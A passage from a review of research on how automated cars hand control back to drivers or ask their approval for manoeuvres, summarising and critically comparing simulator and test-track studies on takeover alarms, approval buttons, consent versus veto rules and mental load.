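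Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle. Having their hands on the wheel did not help. Of the 30 drivers given the extra reminder, 9 crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 trained drivers without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Inattention explains only some of these crashes. Most of the drivers who crashed had their eyes on the road ahead throughout the last 5 seconds, including all five who crashed after reading the manual. Looking away did make a crash more likely. Among the trained drivers, about 6 of the 16 who crashed glanced away in that time, compared with about 3 of the 44 who avoided the obstacle.

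The drivers who crashed had not expected to have to act. Many said that they had trusted the car to brake or steer, and 11 of the 16 trained drivers who crashed said that they had realised too late that it wouldn't. A driver who sees an obstacle 3 seconds away and waits a second or two to see whether the car will respond has used up most of the time available. On a seven-point scale of trust, drivers who crashed averaged 6.2 and those who didn't averaged 3.8, though they gave these ratings after the event, so the outcome may have affected their answers. Still, after half an hour of faultless driving by the car, some drivers seem to have relied on it despite what they had learned in the classroom.

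The 28% figure is not an estimate for public roads, because the track had no other traffic, two test leaders sat in the car, and some drivers said that hitting the target would probably have been harmless. A simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, agrees with the general direction of the result. Drivers in that study made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and with less time to collision, when the car was driving than when they were driving.

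When a driver is watching the road but expects the car to brake, a reminder to watch the road can't correct that expectation, but a takeover request can if the driver understands it to mean that the car will not handle the hazard ahead. Victor and colleagues did not test takeover requests, so their results can't show how many of the 21 crashes one would have prevented.

### Naming the control to use

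A driver who knows they must act may still be unsure which part of the driving they must take back. Wang, Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Machine Interfaces and Vehicle Automation*, compared two sets of messages in a simulator study of 54 drivers in two equal groups. One group saw red text reading "Takeover control", followed about 5 seconds later by a beep. The other group got a text, a pictogram and a spoken message together, and these depended on the level of automation.

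| Level and situation | Specific message | Takeover time, plain message | Takeover time, specific message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (car controls speed only), heavy rain | "Takeover from ACC", foot on brake | 7.00 s | 4.64 s |
| Level 2, lane markings disappear | "Takeover steering", hands on wheel | 3.25 s | 2.27 s |
| Level 3, traffic jam with a swerving car | "Takeover control", foot and hands | 5.89 s | 4.90 s |

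Adaptive cruise control (ACC) keeps a set speed and a distance from the vehicle ahead. Average times were shorter with the specific messages at every level, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret, because the group with the plain message also heard its sound about 5 seconds later. At Level 3 both groups got the same words, so any advantage there must come from the voice, the pictogram, the timing or chance.

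The specific messages named a control, such as the brake or the wheel, and left the manoeuvre to the driver. In the traffic jam, the display didn't indicate whether to brake or change lanes. Wang and colleagues measured speed, braking and lane position rather than whether drivers chose the right manoeuvre, so their study provides little evidence on that question. Two results suggest that clearer wording may help. At Level 1, drivers with the specific message slowed more gently after the takeover, with an average peak deceleration of 0.33 m/s², compared with 1.65 in the other group. At Level 3, drivers with the specific message looked at the instrument panel an average of 1.4 times around the takeover, compared with 3.2 in the other group, perhaps because they didn't have to read the message. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US charity that co-sponsored the research, acknowledges that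 the benefits were not consistent across measures and scenarios.

### What the alarm should tell the driver

A driver who is told only to "take over" must work out both what the problem is and what the options are. The results of Eriksson and colleagues suggest that the most useful information to add is whether the next lane is free. The carpet, which showed this, worked about as well as the arrow, which showed drivers what to do. The carpet may be the better default because it leaves the decision to the driver. However, the arrow led to quicker and stronger braking, which could matter when the lead time is very short.

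The alarm should also make clear that the car will not brake or steer for the hazard, because drivers on the test track wrongly expected it to. Naming the control to use is sensible when the driver takes back only part of the driving, though the evidence for this is weak. Drivers need to recognise any message without decoding it, which favours plain words and familiar symbols over a buzz on one side.

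Showing drivers more information does not reliably help. In a study from Safe-D National UTC, a US transport research centre, head-up displays had no significant effect on drivers' situation awareness. *Measuring and Predicting Drivers' Takeover Readiness and Supporting Takeover Transitions* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that drivers were less likely to collide with a second hazard during the takeover when conspicuous cues directed their attention. However, only 12 people took part, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's summary.

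A car can also pass on only what it has detected. In the delivery van example, the sensors can't see the oncoming lane, so the car has no basis for showing a green carpet or an arrow. It could still display "Take over: stopped van, oncoming lane not visible", so the driver would know where to look before pulling out.

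## How drivers approve or refuse what the car proposes

Much of the evidence on how drivers answer a car's requests for approval comes from driving-simulator experiments at Ulm University in Germany. Since 2016, researchers there have tested several kinds of request, mostly for overtaking on two-lane rural roads.

### From the alert to the manoeuvre

Walch, Sieber and colleagues, in *Towards Cooperative Driving*, set out the sequence in 2016:

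1. The car detects a limit or an uncertainty, such as an object in its lane that it can't identify.
2. An alert tells the driver what the problem is, and the car slows down.
3. The car searches for a solution. If it finds none, it issues a takeover request.
4. If it finds one or more, it displays them and asks the driver to choose.
5. The driver looks at the road and answers. If the driver accepts a proposal, the automation carries it out, and the display confirms what the car is about to do.
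6. If the driver declines or doesn't answer, the car issues a takeover request. If the driver ignores that too, the car stops.

Later versions let the driver cancel while the car is still moving out of its lane. In the 2016 sequence, a refusal turns the indirect-response alarm into a direct-response one. That makes sense if the car has no other safe plan, but a driver who refuses may want the car to wait behind the obstacle if it can.

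In the experiment, 32 drivers watched film trailers on a tablet while a simulated car drove along a rural road at 80 km/h. About 200 metres before a broken-down vehicle, the car warned of an unidentified obstacle for 4 seconds and slowed to 40 km/h, which gave drivers about 18 seconds in all. It then offered to turn right before the obstacle or hand over control, and in half the trials it also offered to pass on the left. Drivers answered by touching the tablet or by speaking, with an experimenter standing in for the speech recogniser.

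Drivers took a median of 10.4 seconds to answer by touch after the options appeared and 11.9 seconds by speech, though the speech figure includes the experimenter's own reaction time. They took slightly longer with three options (11.1 seconds) than with two (10.3 seconds). Counting the 4-second warning, a typical answer by touch came more than 14 seconds after the alarm. A driver who refused at that point had less than 4 seconds left to take over, although the car was moving slowly and could stop by itself. Designers who put a question before a takeover request therefore need to sound the alarm earlier.

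In a third of the trials, a sign closed the side road and made the car's proposals unlawful, so drivers should have taken over. Drivers accepted 238 of 256 lawful proposals (93%) and 19 of 128 unlawful ones (15%). Ten drivers made those 19 errors, and three of them said they had misread the sign. Most drivers were evidently not approving everything, but the experimenters had warned them that some proposals would break traffic rules and had offered a prize that depended partly on avoiding violations. A car owner has less reason to check a proposal after a long run of good ones.

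### What the car does if the driver stays silent

At level 5 of the ten-level scale, the car follows a consent rule and acts only if the driver approves, while at level 6 it follows a veto rule and acts unless the driver refuses.

In a simulator study by Muslim and colleagues, 40 drivers tried two rules for automated lane changes. Pressing a button approved the lane change under one rule and stopped it under the other. The car had slowed to 20 km/h behind a traffic jam while cars in the next lane passed at 60 km/h.

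| | Consent rule | Veto rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed the button | 36 | 15 |
| Took over without pressing it | 2 | 0 |
| Did neither | 2 | 25 |
| Automatic lane changes | 36 | 25 |

The 25 drivers who let the car change lanes under the veto rule had all approved the same manoeuvre under the consent rule, so most of them probably did agree to it. Of the 15 who vetoed it, 12 then took over the driving, and nine of those 12 changed lanes by hand. These nine wanted to overtake, but apparently not at the time or in the way the car proposed.

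A driver who presses a button has made a decision but may not have looked. Under the consent rule, 11 drivers approved without checking the mirror on the side they were moving to (31% of automatic lane changes). Under the veto rule, six drivers failed to check it before the car moved (24%). Under both rules, the average time headway to a vehicle in the next lane was about half a second, compared with the 3 seconds that Muslim and colleagues give as the recommended value, but nobody crashed.

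Drivers rated the veto system lowest for trust, and they complained that six seconds was too short to decide whether to cancel the lane change while faster cars were passing. However, its trust rating was statistically significantly lower only than those of the two designs that never changed lanes by themselves, so the study is only weak evidence that drivers trust a consent rule more than a veto rule.

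The stronger argument for consent is that if the driver misses the alarm, the car just stays in the jam and loses some time. Under the veto rule, it would change lanes with nobody checking. That may be acceptable if the car has established that the lane is free and is asking only about the driver's preference, but not behind the delivery van, where the car asks because it can't see whether the oncoming lane is clear and would pull into it anyway if the driver were asleep.

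### One tap, two taps or a held finger

When the car needs the driver's approval before it acts, the main danger is a hasty or accidental press. *Touch Screen Maneuver Approval Mechanisms for Highly Automated Vehicles* (Walch, Baumann and colleagues, 2017) compares a plain button with two safeguards. With the plain button, one tap started the manoeuvre. With the first safeguard, the driver tapped "plan overtaking", heard a reminder to check the left lane, and then tapped "lane free". With the second, the button stayed inactive for 3.5 to 6 seconds.

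Eighteen participants, three of them without a driving licence, played a quiz on a tablet while the simulated car drove. The car asked for help behind a slower car, behind a stationary car and at a T-junction where it had to give way. Each participant faced all three situations with each of the three buttons.

| Button | Trials | Wrong approvals | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tap | 54 | 4 | One head-on collision, two overtakes on an unclear stretch that the car finished just in time, one merge that the driver cancelled |
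| Confirmation | 54 | 0 | |
| Countdown | 54 | 2 | One head-on collision, one merge that the driver cancelled |

The simulated car had no safety function to stop a bad manoeuvre, so the driver's cancel button was the only protection. Before each of the six errors, the participant had used that button successfully at least once, so unfamiliarity with it is unlikely to explain the errors.

The confirmation may work because the driver has to state something about the road ("lane free") instead of accepting an offer. The difference between four errors and none in 54 trials could still be chance. The extra tap hardly affected mental load, which participants rated at 3.3 to 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 7 for all three buttons. Fifteen of the 18 participants found the single tap the most self-explanatory, but participants most often chose the confirmation as suitable for overtaking. The researchers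 did not report how long drivers took to approve.

Another option is to make the driver keep approving. *Click or Hold* (Walch, Mühl and colleagues, 2018) compared two versions of an overtaking system. In one, the car started overtaking after a click and then displayed a cancel button. In the other, the driver had to hold the button until the car reached the oncoming lane, and letting go cancelled the manoeuvre. The 16 participants made 12 overtakes each. They gave clicking a usability score of 91.6 out of 100 and holding 84.5, a significant difference, though both scores are high. Fourteen would not have preferred to overtake by hand with either version. No traffic was approaching when the car asked for approval, so the trials give no information on errors or on how fast drivers cancel.

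### Approving with a car coming the other way

In *Cooperative Overtaking*, Walch, Woide and colleagues (2019) used the same two buttons and added oncoming traffic. The 32 drivers, aged 24 on average, did a memory task on the touchscreen in which they compared each letter with one they had seen shortly before. When the simulated car caught up with a vehicle doing 70 km/h, it followed 18 metres behind, replaced the task with the question "Would you like to overtake?" and waited. The drivers knew the vehicle ahead was blocking the car's sensors.

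In the first 12 trials, the road was clear whenever the car asked for approval. Drivers approved after 2.5 seconds on average, and neither the type of button nor the difficulty of the memory task affected how long they took. They may have been so much faster than the drivers in the 2016 study because they had only a single, familiar question to answer.

The next trial looked the same, but an oncoming car was 246 metres away and travelling at 100 km/h when the question appeared. The gap was closing at 170 km/h, so the two cars would pass each other about 5 seconds later. Drivers only had to wait that long before approving, and a quarter of them did.

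| Before the successful overtake | Click (16 drivers) | Hold (16 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| The driver waited for the oncoming car to pass | 4 | 4 |
| The driver approved too early and cancelled without the system's help | 1 | 3 |
| The system had to cancel at least once | 11 | 9 |

The system could cancel the overtaking because its sensors regained their view as the car moved out. It then steered back behind the slower vehicle and asked again. For six of the drivers who clicked, the system had to cancel twice. On average, the oncoming car was 75 metres away when the system cancelled, and at the original closing speed the two cars would have met in about a second and a half.

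These figures overestimate the error rate in ordinary driving. Walch and colleagues deliberately chose the short following distance to provoke mistakes, and 12 clear roads in a row had given drivers little reason to expect traffic. Some drivers may also have been testing the system. One said she had tried approving and cancelling to see round the vehicle in front, and the researchers suspect that others kept pressing because they had learned that the car would prevent a collision.

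A vehicle was following the car, so drivers also needed to make sure that it wasn't about to overtake them. Eye tracking showed that in the trial with oncoming traffic, only 6 of the 27 drivers with usable recordings looked in the rear-view mirror before they first answered.

#### How fast drivers cancelled

Drivers who were holding the button cancelled after a median of 0.12 seconds, compared with 2.04 seconds for those who had to click again. The oncoming car was still 164 metres away when the holding group cancelled and 92 metres away when the clicking group did. Walch and colleagues recommend holding for this reason. One driver said that he had lifted his finger by reflex and would have thought of a cancel button far too late.

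The size of the advantage is doubtful because it rests on five cancellations by lifting the finger and three by clicking. People usually need about 0.2 seconds to respond even to a simple signal they expect, so a release after 0.12 seconds is unlikely to be a response to something the driver saw after pressing. The researchers discarded four other releases, which came after 0.15 seconds on average with no car approaching, because the touchscreen had probably lost track of the finger. Some of the five they kept may have the same cause. The general idea is still sound, since lifting a finger takes less time than finding a button. A real car would need to tolerate brief releases when it hits a pothole, or have a physical button where the driver's arm can rest.

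### Seeing far enough to judge

An approval is useful only if the driver can see something that the car can't. Suppose the car proposes to overtake a vehicle doing 70 km/h. It starts 18 metres behind, accelerates at 2 m/s² to 100 km/h and pulls in 18 metres ahead. If both vehicles are 4.5 metres long, overtaking takes about 7.5 seconds. In that time the car covers roughly 190 metres and an oncoming car at 100 km/h covers roughly 210, so the driver needs to see about 400 metres of clear road.

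From 18 metres behind the vehicle ahead, the driver can't see nearly that far. Suppose the road is straight with lanes 3.5 metres wide, the vehicle ahead is 1.8 metres wide, and the driver sits 0.4 metres left of the car's centre line and 2 metres behind its front bumper. The vehicle ahead then completely hides an oncoming car that is more than about 160 metres away. From 45 metres back, the limit is about 380 metres. If the driver's car moves half a metre to the left, the vehicle ahead no longer hides any of the oncoming lane.

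A careful driver who approves from 18 metres back is therefore still guessing about most of the road. This is acceptable only if the car can turn back once its sensors have a view. Drivers in the 2019 experiment criticised the short distance, and Walch and colleagues recommend that the car ask early, keep further back and move towards the centre of the road. However, a poor view doesn't explain every error. When the system had to cancel, the oncoming car was typically less than 90 metres away at the moment the driver approved, close enough that it would normally be in view.

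In *Should I stay or Should I go?* (Pichen, Figalová and Baumann, 2022), a simulated automated car approached a van doing 70 km/h and offered to overtake it from 45 metres behind. Before answering, drivers could use a "Sneak Peek" function to shift the car sideways within its lane for a better view, as people do when they drive themselves. If the driver ignored the offer, the car followed the van until the van turned off.

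The 27 drivers made nine approaches with each of two sets of controls. With one, they moved the car by turning the steering wheel and approved by pushing the indicator lever. With the other, they used a slider and a button on a touchscreen.

| | Steering wheel and indicator | Touchscreen |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to approve | 6.9 s | 14.3 s |
| Share of that time looking at the oncoming road | 97% | 77% |
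| Usability score out of 100 | 87.7 | 80.3 |

Drivers used the function to shift the car in 83% of the approaches, and more often when the van hid more of the road. The share was 64% when the van kept to the right of its lane, where it hid less, and more than 90% when it drove in the centre or on the left. Drivers also spent longer looking when the van was on the left (9.6 seconds) than when it was on the right (6.0 seconds).

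These approvals took much longer than the 2.5 seconds in the 2019 study, partly because drivers usefully took time to look. The touchscreen added a less useful delay, because drivers had to take their eyes off the road to operate the slider. Even so, 15 of the 27 drivers preferred its button for approving, partly because the indicator already has another meaning. A good design might use the wheel for looking and a physical button for approving.

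Drivers accepted 97.7% of the offers, and five of those approvals, or about 1%, led to a collision or forced an oncoming car to slow down. This result can't be compared directly with the much worse one from 2019, because the earlier experiment timed a car to arrive just as drivers answered, while this one had only light oncoming traffic. Pichen and colleagues also had no condition without the sideways movement, so they can't show how many errors it prevented. The case for the movement rests on the geometry and on drivers using it most when their view was poorest.

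### Looking as a form of approval

Pressing a button is an extra step for a driver who has already checked the road, and drivers can press it instead of checking. *Shift the gaze*, a recent preprint by Illgner, Miličić and Baumann from Ulm University and BMW, cites earlier work in which drivers who confirmed a lane change on a touchscreen monitored the road less than those who confirmed it with natural actions such as steering. The preprint examines whether the car could treat the driver's gaze as the answer to its proposal.

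In a simulator study, 124 BMW employees supervised a Level 2 car through roundabouts, give-way junctions and traffic lights. Some drivers confirmed each manoeuvre with the accelerator or a button on the steering wheel, and if they didn't, the car stopped at the line. For the others, the car went ahead once the way appeared clear and they had looked in the required directions, such as left and straight ahead at a roundabout. An experimenter watched these drivers and triggered the manoeuvres.

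Within a second before or after the manoeuvre began, 29 of 30 drivers in the gaze group and 16 of 21 in the button group looked along the planned path for at least 0.2 seconds. At one roundabout, the car set off, by design, in front of a vehicle that had right of way. There, the share of drivers looking along the path fell by 6.6 percentage points per second, whereas it rose by 6.5 points per second when drivers wanted to go. A driver's gaze might therefore show whether they agree with the manoeuvre.

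That is not yet a working approval method. The comparison depends on a single roundabout, the eye tracker had an error of about 5 degrees, and nobody tested a car that sets off in response to this shift of gaze. Looking is also weaker evidence of consent than pressing a control. On the test track described earlier, drivers looked straight at an obstacle and still hit it because they expected the car to act.

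If a glance can start a manoeuvre, drivers need an easy way to stop it. Illgner and colleagues let some drivers brake without turning off the automation. In the gaze group, these drivers braked in 25% of potentially hazardous situations, such as when pedestrians stood beside a crossing, compared with 13% when braking ended the automation. Every driver in the gaze group also intervened both times the car set off in front of traffic with right of way. However, they had been told to be ready to intervene at any time, and a Level 3 driver reading a book would be less prepared.

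### Correcting the car's prediction

Drivers can approve or refuse only the manoeuvres that the car proposes. Sometimes the car proposes nothing because it has wrongly predicted what other drivers will do. For example, it may predict that a slow truck in the right-hand lane will keep going straight, while the driver can see that the lane is about to end and the truck will have to move over.

The system in *Hybrid Eyes* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2022) lets the driver supply this missing prediction. The driver looks at the truck and taps the steering wheel twice. An eye tracker identifies the truck, a sound confirms the selection, and the display colours the truck red. The automation then treats the truck as likely to move into the car's lane and recalculates its plan. The car may slow down, change lanes or carry on as before. The double tap replaced a spoken command, which could be too slow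 when vehicles approached each other quickly.

The driver starts this exchange without a request from the car, so it isn't an alarm. As in manoeuvre approval, the driver contributes a judgement while the automation keeps driving. But the driver has less power here, because the automation decides what to do with the information.

Fifteen drivers drove on a simulated motorway without the system, then with it, then without it again. Each marked a vehicle about ten times on average, and 49% of these inputs changed what the car did. The car came within 2 seconds of the vehicle ahead 4.8 times per drive, down from 7.0. Ratings of trust and user experience did not change significantly.

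The drivers' main complaint was that they couldn't tell what their input would do. Eleven of the 15 said the car's behaviour afterwards was sometimes unclear, and nine found it annoying or confusing when they marked a vehicle and nothing noticeable happened. There was often a reason for this. For example, the car ignored vehicles more than 100 metres away when planning, and a vehicle that was far enough ahead or pulling away might require no response. Five drivers disliked it when the car reacted at once, sometimes by changing lanes.

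An approve button avoids this confusion because the driver knows in advance which manoeuvre it will start. Wang and colleagues suggest combining the two, so the driver can either mark a vehicle and let the car decide how to respond, or tell the car what to do.

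## Experiments that compare taking over with approving

To show which kind of alarm works better, a study needs the same drivers to respond both ways in the same situation. Takeover studies and approval studies used different drivers, roads and deadlines, so comparing their results can't show this. Three simulator studies come close to the comparison needed. In one, approving a lane change took about as long as making it by hand, but drivers checked the mirror less often when approving. In another, drivers found approving less demanding than driving, and the third found no clear difference in mental load. None of the three tested an urgent situation or compared how often drivers gave the wrong answer.

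The three studies don't use the terms direct-response and indirect-response alarm, so the comparison depends on what each system required the driver to do.

### Overtaking a traffic jam by hand or by button

Muslim and colleagues gave each of their 40 drivers, aged 22 to 69, four designs. Two automated the lane changes, one under the consent rule and the other under the veto rule. With the other two, drivers had to make any lane change by hand. One of these only displayed a message about the slow traffic. The other also advised the driver to take over and overtake, which makes it a direct-response alarm, though drivers were free to ignore it.

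This advice and the request for approval are the closest match between the two kinds of alarm. In both, the car slowed behind the same traffic jam while cars passed in the next lane 10 seconds apart. The car gave a message about the traffic with a sound, and 4 seconds later it displayed the advice or the request for 6 seconds. No hazard limited the driver's time to respond, because the car could follow the jam for as long as necessary.

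| | Advice to overtake by hand | Request for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers who followed the advice or approved | 37 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Lane changes without a mirror check | 0 of 37 | 11 of 36 |
| Average time headway in the next lane | 0.83 s | 0.47 s |
| Average time with the automation on | 278 s | 381 s |

The average time from detecting the jam to starting the lane change was similar for the two designs, and significantly shorter than with the design that only displayed a message. With that design, 34 drivers still eventually took over and changed lanes, so the advice got drivers to overtake sooner but hardly changed how many did so.

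A driver could take the wheel as soon as the message about the traffic appeared, but the approve button worked only from the fourth second to the tenth. This ruled out very early and very late approvals, so the similar averages don't show that drivers needed the same time to decide. Four drivers also fell asleep while the car was driving, which affected their reaction times, and Muslim and colleagues don't report which designs those four were using.

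The two designs differed most clearly in mirror checks. Everyone who changed lanes by hand looked in the mirror for at least 2 seconds before steering, whereas nearly a third of those who approved the lane change didn't look at all. Since the same people drove with both designs, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance or a careless group of drivers.

The difference in headway is less certain, because Muslim and colleagues report no statistical test of it and it varied widely between drivers. Neither design produced comfortable gaps, even though the cars in the next lane were far enough apart to allow them.

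Over the whole drive, drivers looked away from the road and mirrors for a smaller share of the time when they could approve a lane change than when they were advised to overtake by hand. Some drivers using the approval design were watching the road ahead when the car began to move sideways, so they were attentive but looking in the wrong direction. When Muslim and colleagues asked drivers how well they could focus on traffic during a lane change, the answers were about the same for all four designs.

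With approval, the automation stayed on for about 100 seconds longer per drive, because drivers who overtake by hand have to switch it back on afterwards. Even so, drivers were more willing to use the two designs in which they changed lanes themselves. Muslim and colleagues suggest that this was because these designs spared drivers a critical decision. That explanation fits the message-only design better than the one that advised overtaking, since 37 drivers decided to follow the advice and then had to steer as well. Drivers may instead have preferred to control how the car moved into faster traffic. The study did not measure mental load, so it can't show whether drivers found approving easier.

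### Helping a stopped car in city traffic

In *Bridging system limits with human–machine-cooperation*, Brand, Baumann and Schmitz (2024) compared four responses, from pressing a button to driving the car. Their simulated car had high automation (Level 4), which means it can bring itself to a safe stop without the driver's help. The 36 drivers, aged 45 on average, played games on a tablet during a city drive of about 15 minutes.

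The car stopped in five places because it couldn't interpret what another road user was doing:

- a pedestrian at a crossing gestured that he didn't want to cross;
- a cyclist with right of way had stopped at a junction to look at her phone;
- the driver of a car standing before a crossing waved the automated car past;
- an oncoming driver at a narrow point flashed the headlights to give way;
- a bus driver, whose path another vehicle was blocking, gestured for the automated car to go first.

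Each time, a message and a sound alerted the driver that help was needed. The driver had to judge whether it was safe to go and then respond, in a different way on each of four drives. Afterwards, drivers rated from 0 to 15 how much they had needed to "perceive, think and decide".

| Driver's response | What the car still did | Average mental demand | Ranked it first | Ranked it last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
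| Press a touchscreen button once | Steered, set its speed and watched the surroundings | 6.19 | 11 | 10 |
| Hold the handbrake button | Steered and drove at 15 km/h | 6.31 | 10 | 4 |
| Push the gear selector to set the speed | Steered | 7.08 | 7 | 9 |
| Drive with the wheel and pedals | Nothing | 8.06 | 8 | 13 |

Manual driving was significantly more demanding than pressing or holding a button. The difference was moderate, at a little under 2 points or about half a standard deviation. Drivers also found manual driving less comfortable and more disruptive. Four mentioned having to put the tablet away, and five mentioned having to move their attention entirely to the road.

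Brand and colleagues collected only ratings, rankings and the reasons drivers gave for them, so the study can't show whether drivers answered faster, looked more carefully or made fewer mistakes with any of the responses. Nothing unexpected happened once the car moved off, so a driver who pressed the button without looking would have been as safe as one who checked.

Drivers disagreed about the single press more than the average ratings suggest. More drivers ranked it first than any other method, but ten ranked it last, and eight drivers objected that it gave them no control. Holding the button had the best average rank (2.1, compared with 2.5 for the single press, 2.6 for the gear selector and 2.8 for manual driving). Holding the button was nearly as easy as pressing it once, and the car stopped if the driver let go.

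Drivers' preferences also depended on the situation. For the pedestrian who didn't want to cross, more than twice as many drivers switched from their overall favourite to a response with less involvement as to one with more. In the other four situations, the shift was towards more involvement. Drivers said 27 times that they had switched to manual driving for a particular situation because it was unsafe, but nobody gave that reason for switching to the single press.

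Drivers gave high ratings of perceived safety for all four responses, including pressing a button. The ratings did not differ significantly, though Brand and colleagues had expected drivers to feel safer when they were more involved. The preference for manual driving suggests that drivers would want an easy way to take over even from a car that usually asks for approval, but it doesn't show that they would have been safer at the wheel.

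### A "Go" button, a dialogue and a takeover lever

*Strong Together* (2020) reports an experiment in which 24 drivers, with a median age of 27, helped an overcautious car through two situations. In one, a pedestrian stood beside a crossing but never crossed. In the other, the car had to turn left through gaps in oncoming traffic. Each driver made one drive without being able to intervene and three with different ways of doing so:

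- With the takeover lever, the driver switched to manual driving and later handed control back.
- With the simple interface, the driver tapped "Collaborate" on a touchscreen and then "Go" or "Stop".
- With the dialogue, the car explained what it was waiting for. If the driver offered to help, the car asked whether the pedestrian really wanted to cross, or which gap to take.

The researchers call the first of these a take-over request, although the car issued no request. Drivers intervened when they chose to, so the experiment compares two kinds of response without an alarm and has no lead time or reaction time. The researchers told drivers to reach their destination as soon as possible without giving up comfort, and measured how long they took to get through each situation.

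Drivers got past the pedestrian crossing in 13 seconds on average when they approved with the "Go" button, 14 seconds when they took over with the lever and 24 seconds when they approved through the dialogue. The dialogue was significantly slower than the other two. Without the driver's input, the car would have taken about 40 seconds. The 11-second difference between the two ways of approving was much larger than the one-second difference between the button and taking over. If drivers had used only the dialogue and the lever, taking over would have seemed much faster than approving.

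Times with the lever also varied about twice as much as times with the "Go" button (standard deviations of 7.7 and 3.7 seconds). Some of this difference is expected, because manual drivers choose their own acceleration, whereas the automation pulls away in much the same way each time.

The researchers measured mental load with the Driving Activity Load Index, a questionnaire that adapts the NASA-TLX to driving. The average overall score was 42 with the lever, 39 with the "Go" button and 35 with the dialogue, compared with 17 when drivers couldn't intervene. The three ways of intervening did not differ significantly, but scores varied so much between drivers (standard deviations of 18 to 32 points) that a study of 24 people could easily miss a difference of a few points.

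One component of the score, the demand on drivers' hearing, did differ significantly. Drivers rated it at 32 with the lever and about 21 with either touchscreen interface. This difference is hard to interpret because no takeover alarm sounded. The interviews also did not match the questionnaire well. Drivers described both the lever and the dialogue as stressful, but nobody said this about the "Go" button, even though the dialogue had a lower load score than the button.

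Drivers ranked the "Go" button and the lever almost equally (average ranks of 2.04 and 2.08). The lever gave them a stronger sense of autonomy, while some complained that the buttons offered too little control. Preferences differed between the three studies. Drivers preferred to change lanes by hand in the traffic jam study and were evenly split in this one. In the city study, they favoured less involvement in the overall ranking but moved towards more involvement in four of the five situations.

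### The results side by side

| | Muslim and colleagues | Brand and colleagues | *Strong Together* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 40 | 36 | 24 |
| Situation | Motorway jam at 20 km/h, faster traffic in the next lane | Five places in a city where the car had stopped | Pedestrian crossing and left turn |
| Takeover condition | Yes, on the car's advice; optional | Yes, at the car's request | Yes, but the driver started it |
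| What the driver did to take over | Steered into the next lane | Drove with wheel and pedals | Pushed a lever, then drove |
| What the driver did to approve | Pressed a button to allow the lane change (or, with the veto rule, did nothing) | Pressed a button once or held one down | Tapped "Go", or answered the car's questions |
| Lead time | No hazard; 4 s message, then 6 s request | None; car already stopped | None; no alarm |
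| Reaction time | Time to lane change similar for advice and approval, longer for veto | Not measured | Not measured; 14 s to pass the crossing with the lever, 13 s with "Go", 24 s with the dialogue |
| Correct response | Not measured; mirror unchecked in 0 of 37 manual and 11 of 36 approved lane changes | Not measured | Not measured |
| Mental load | Not measured | 8.1 for manual driving, 6.2 to 6.3 for the buttons (out of 15); significant | 42 with the lever, 35 to 39 with the touchscreen; not significant |

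The largest gap is in the row for correct responses. To compare errors, an experimenter would need to test both people who take over and people who approve in some situations where the driver should wait and some where the driver should go.

Results from separate studies can't fill this gap. Drivers made far more errors in the Ulm study with oncoming traffic than in the takeover study by Eriksson and colleagues, but the difference has more to do with how visible and how expected the other cars were than with the alarms.

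Some other experiments address different questions, although they look like direct comparisons. *From Driver to Supervisor* (Figalová, Bieg and colleagues, 2023) compared the mental load of 30 people on a test track over whole stretches of manual, Level 2 and Level 3 driving, rather than their responses to an alarm. Gold, Damböck and colleagues had drivers monitor the automation, instead of taking over immediately, when it reached a limit, so they had no proposal to approve.

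### Does the alarm make the difference, or the easier movement?

When drivers approve a manoeuvre instead of taking over, they make an easier movement, and the automation carries it out. Either difference could explain a saving in time or mental load.

Brand and colleagues' ratings suggest that approving is less mentally demanding than taking over mostly because drivers don't have to control the car's speed and steering. Drivers got the same message and sound in the same situations and always had to judge whether it was safe to go, so the four responses differed only in what happened after that judgement. Holding a button kept drivers involved until the car was through, but they rated it hardly more demanding than pressing one once. The ratings rose more when drivers also set the speed, and again when they steered.

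Most of the reduction therefore seems to come from not having to operate the car, rather than from an easier decision. The evidence for this gradual increase is only suggestive, because the rating for the gear selector did not differ significantly from the ratings just above and below it. The handbrake button and the gear selector were also unusual controls for moving a car forwards, though drivers rated all four responses as similarly easy to use.

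Leaving part of the driving to the automation doesn't always reduce the driver's mental load. *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator experiment with 32 drivers in which the driver and the automation shared control during a takeover. Sharing control improved safety overall. But when the automation disengaged because another vehicle braked suddenly, it increased the differences between drivers, mainly because some of them found it more mentally demanding. A driver who shares control may have to work out what both the automation and the traffic are doing. An approve button avoids this by keeping the driver's decision separate from the automation's steering.

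The ease of pressing a button also can't explain the missing mirror checks in the traffic jam, because it takes less effort than steering and should leave more time to look. Drivers may have assumed that a car able to change lanes had already checked the next lane. Or the check may be a habit that goes with turning the wheel, so a button doesn't prompt it. If drivers overestimate the car, it should indicate what it hasn't checked. A control that resembles normal driving might restore the check if it depends on habit.

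An experimenter could separate the effect of the movement from the effect of delegation by having drivers make the same movement whether they are taking over or approving. For example, drivers could always put their hands on the wheel and turn it slightly, and then either they or the car would complete the lane change. The input device can matter even when every driver is approving, as Pichen and colleagues found when they compared the steering wheel and indicator with a touchscreen.

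### Differences in information and traffic

A comparison is also unfair if drivers get more information in one condition than in the other. At the left turn in *Strong Together*, both touchscreen interfaces coloured the gaps between oncoming cars green, orange or red by size. The display for drivers using the lever showed only whether the driver or the automation was driving, so they had to judge the gaps themselves. The car also would not turn into a gap that was too small, whatever the driver tapped.

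Some of the touchscreen's benefit at the junction may therefore come from the colours or from this safety check rather than from the type of response. In the takeover study with the green carpet, such information saved drivers about 1.4 seconds even though they all steered by hand. The pedestrian crossing is a fairer test because it had no gaps to colour, and there the "Go" button was only a second faster than the lever.

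The situations in all three studies probably favour approval, because the car could wait safely, still worked properly and needed only a decision. The results therefore help a designer choose between the two alarms for situations like these, but they don't show that approval could replace takeover requests when the automation can't continue.

Repetition could also affect the results. Muslim and colleagues had every driver face the traffic jam four times in a day, and Brand and colleagues used the same five situations in the same order on all four drives. By the last drive, a driver would have known that the pedestrian wasn't going to cross. Both teams varied the order of the designs, so practice shouldn't favour any one of them. But drivers who already know the right answer have less to decide, which could make all the designs seem easier than they would the first time.

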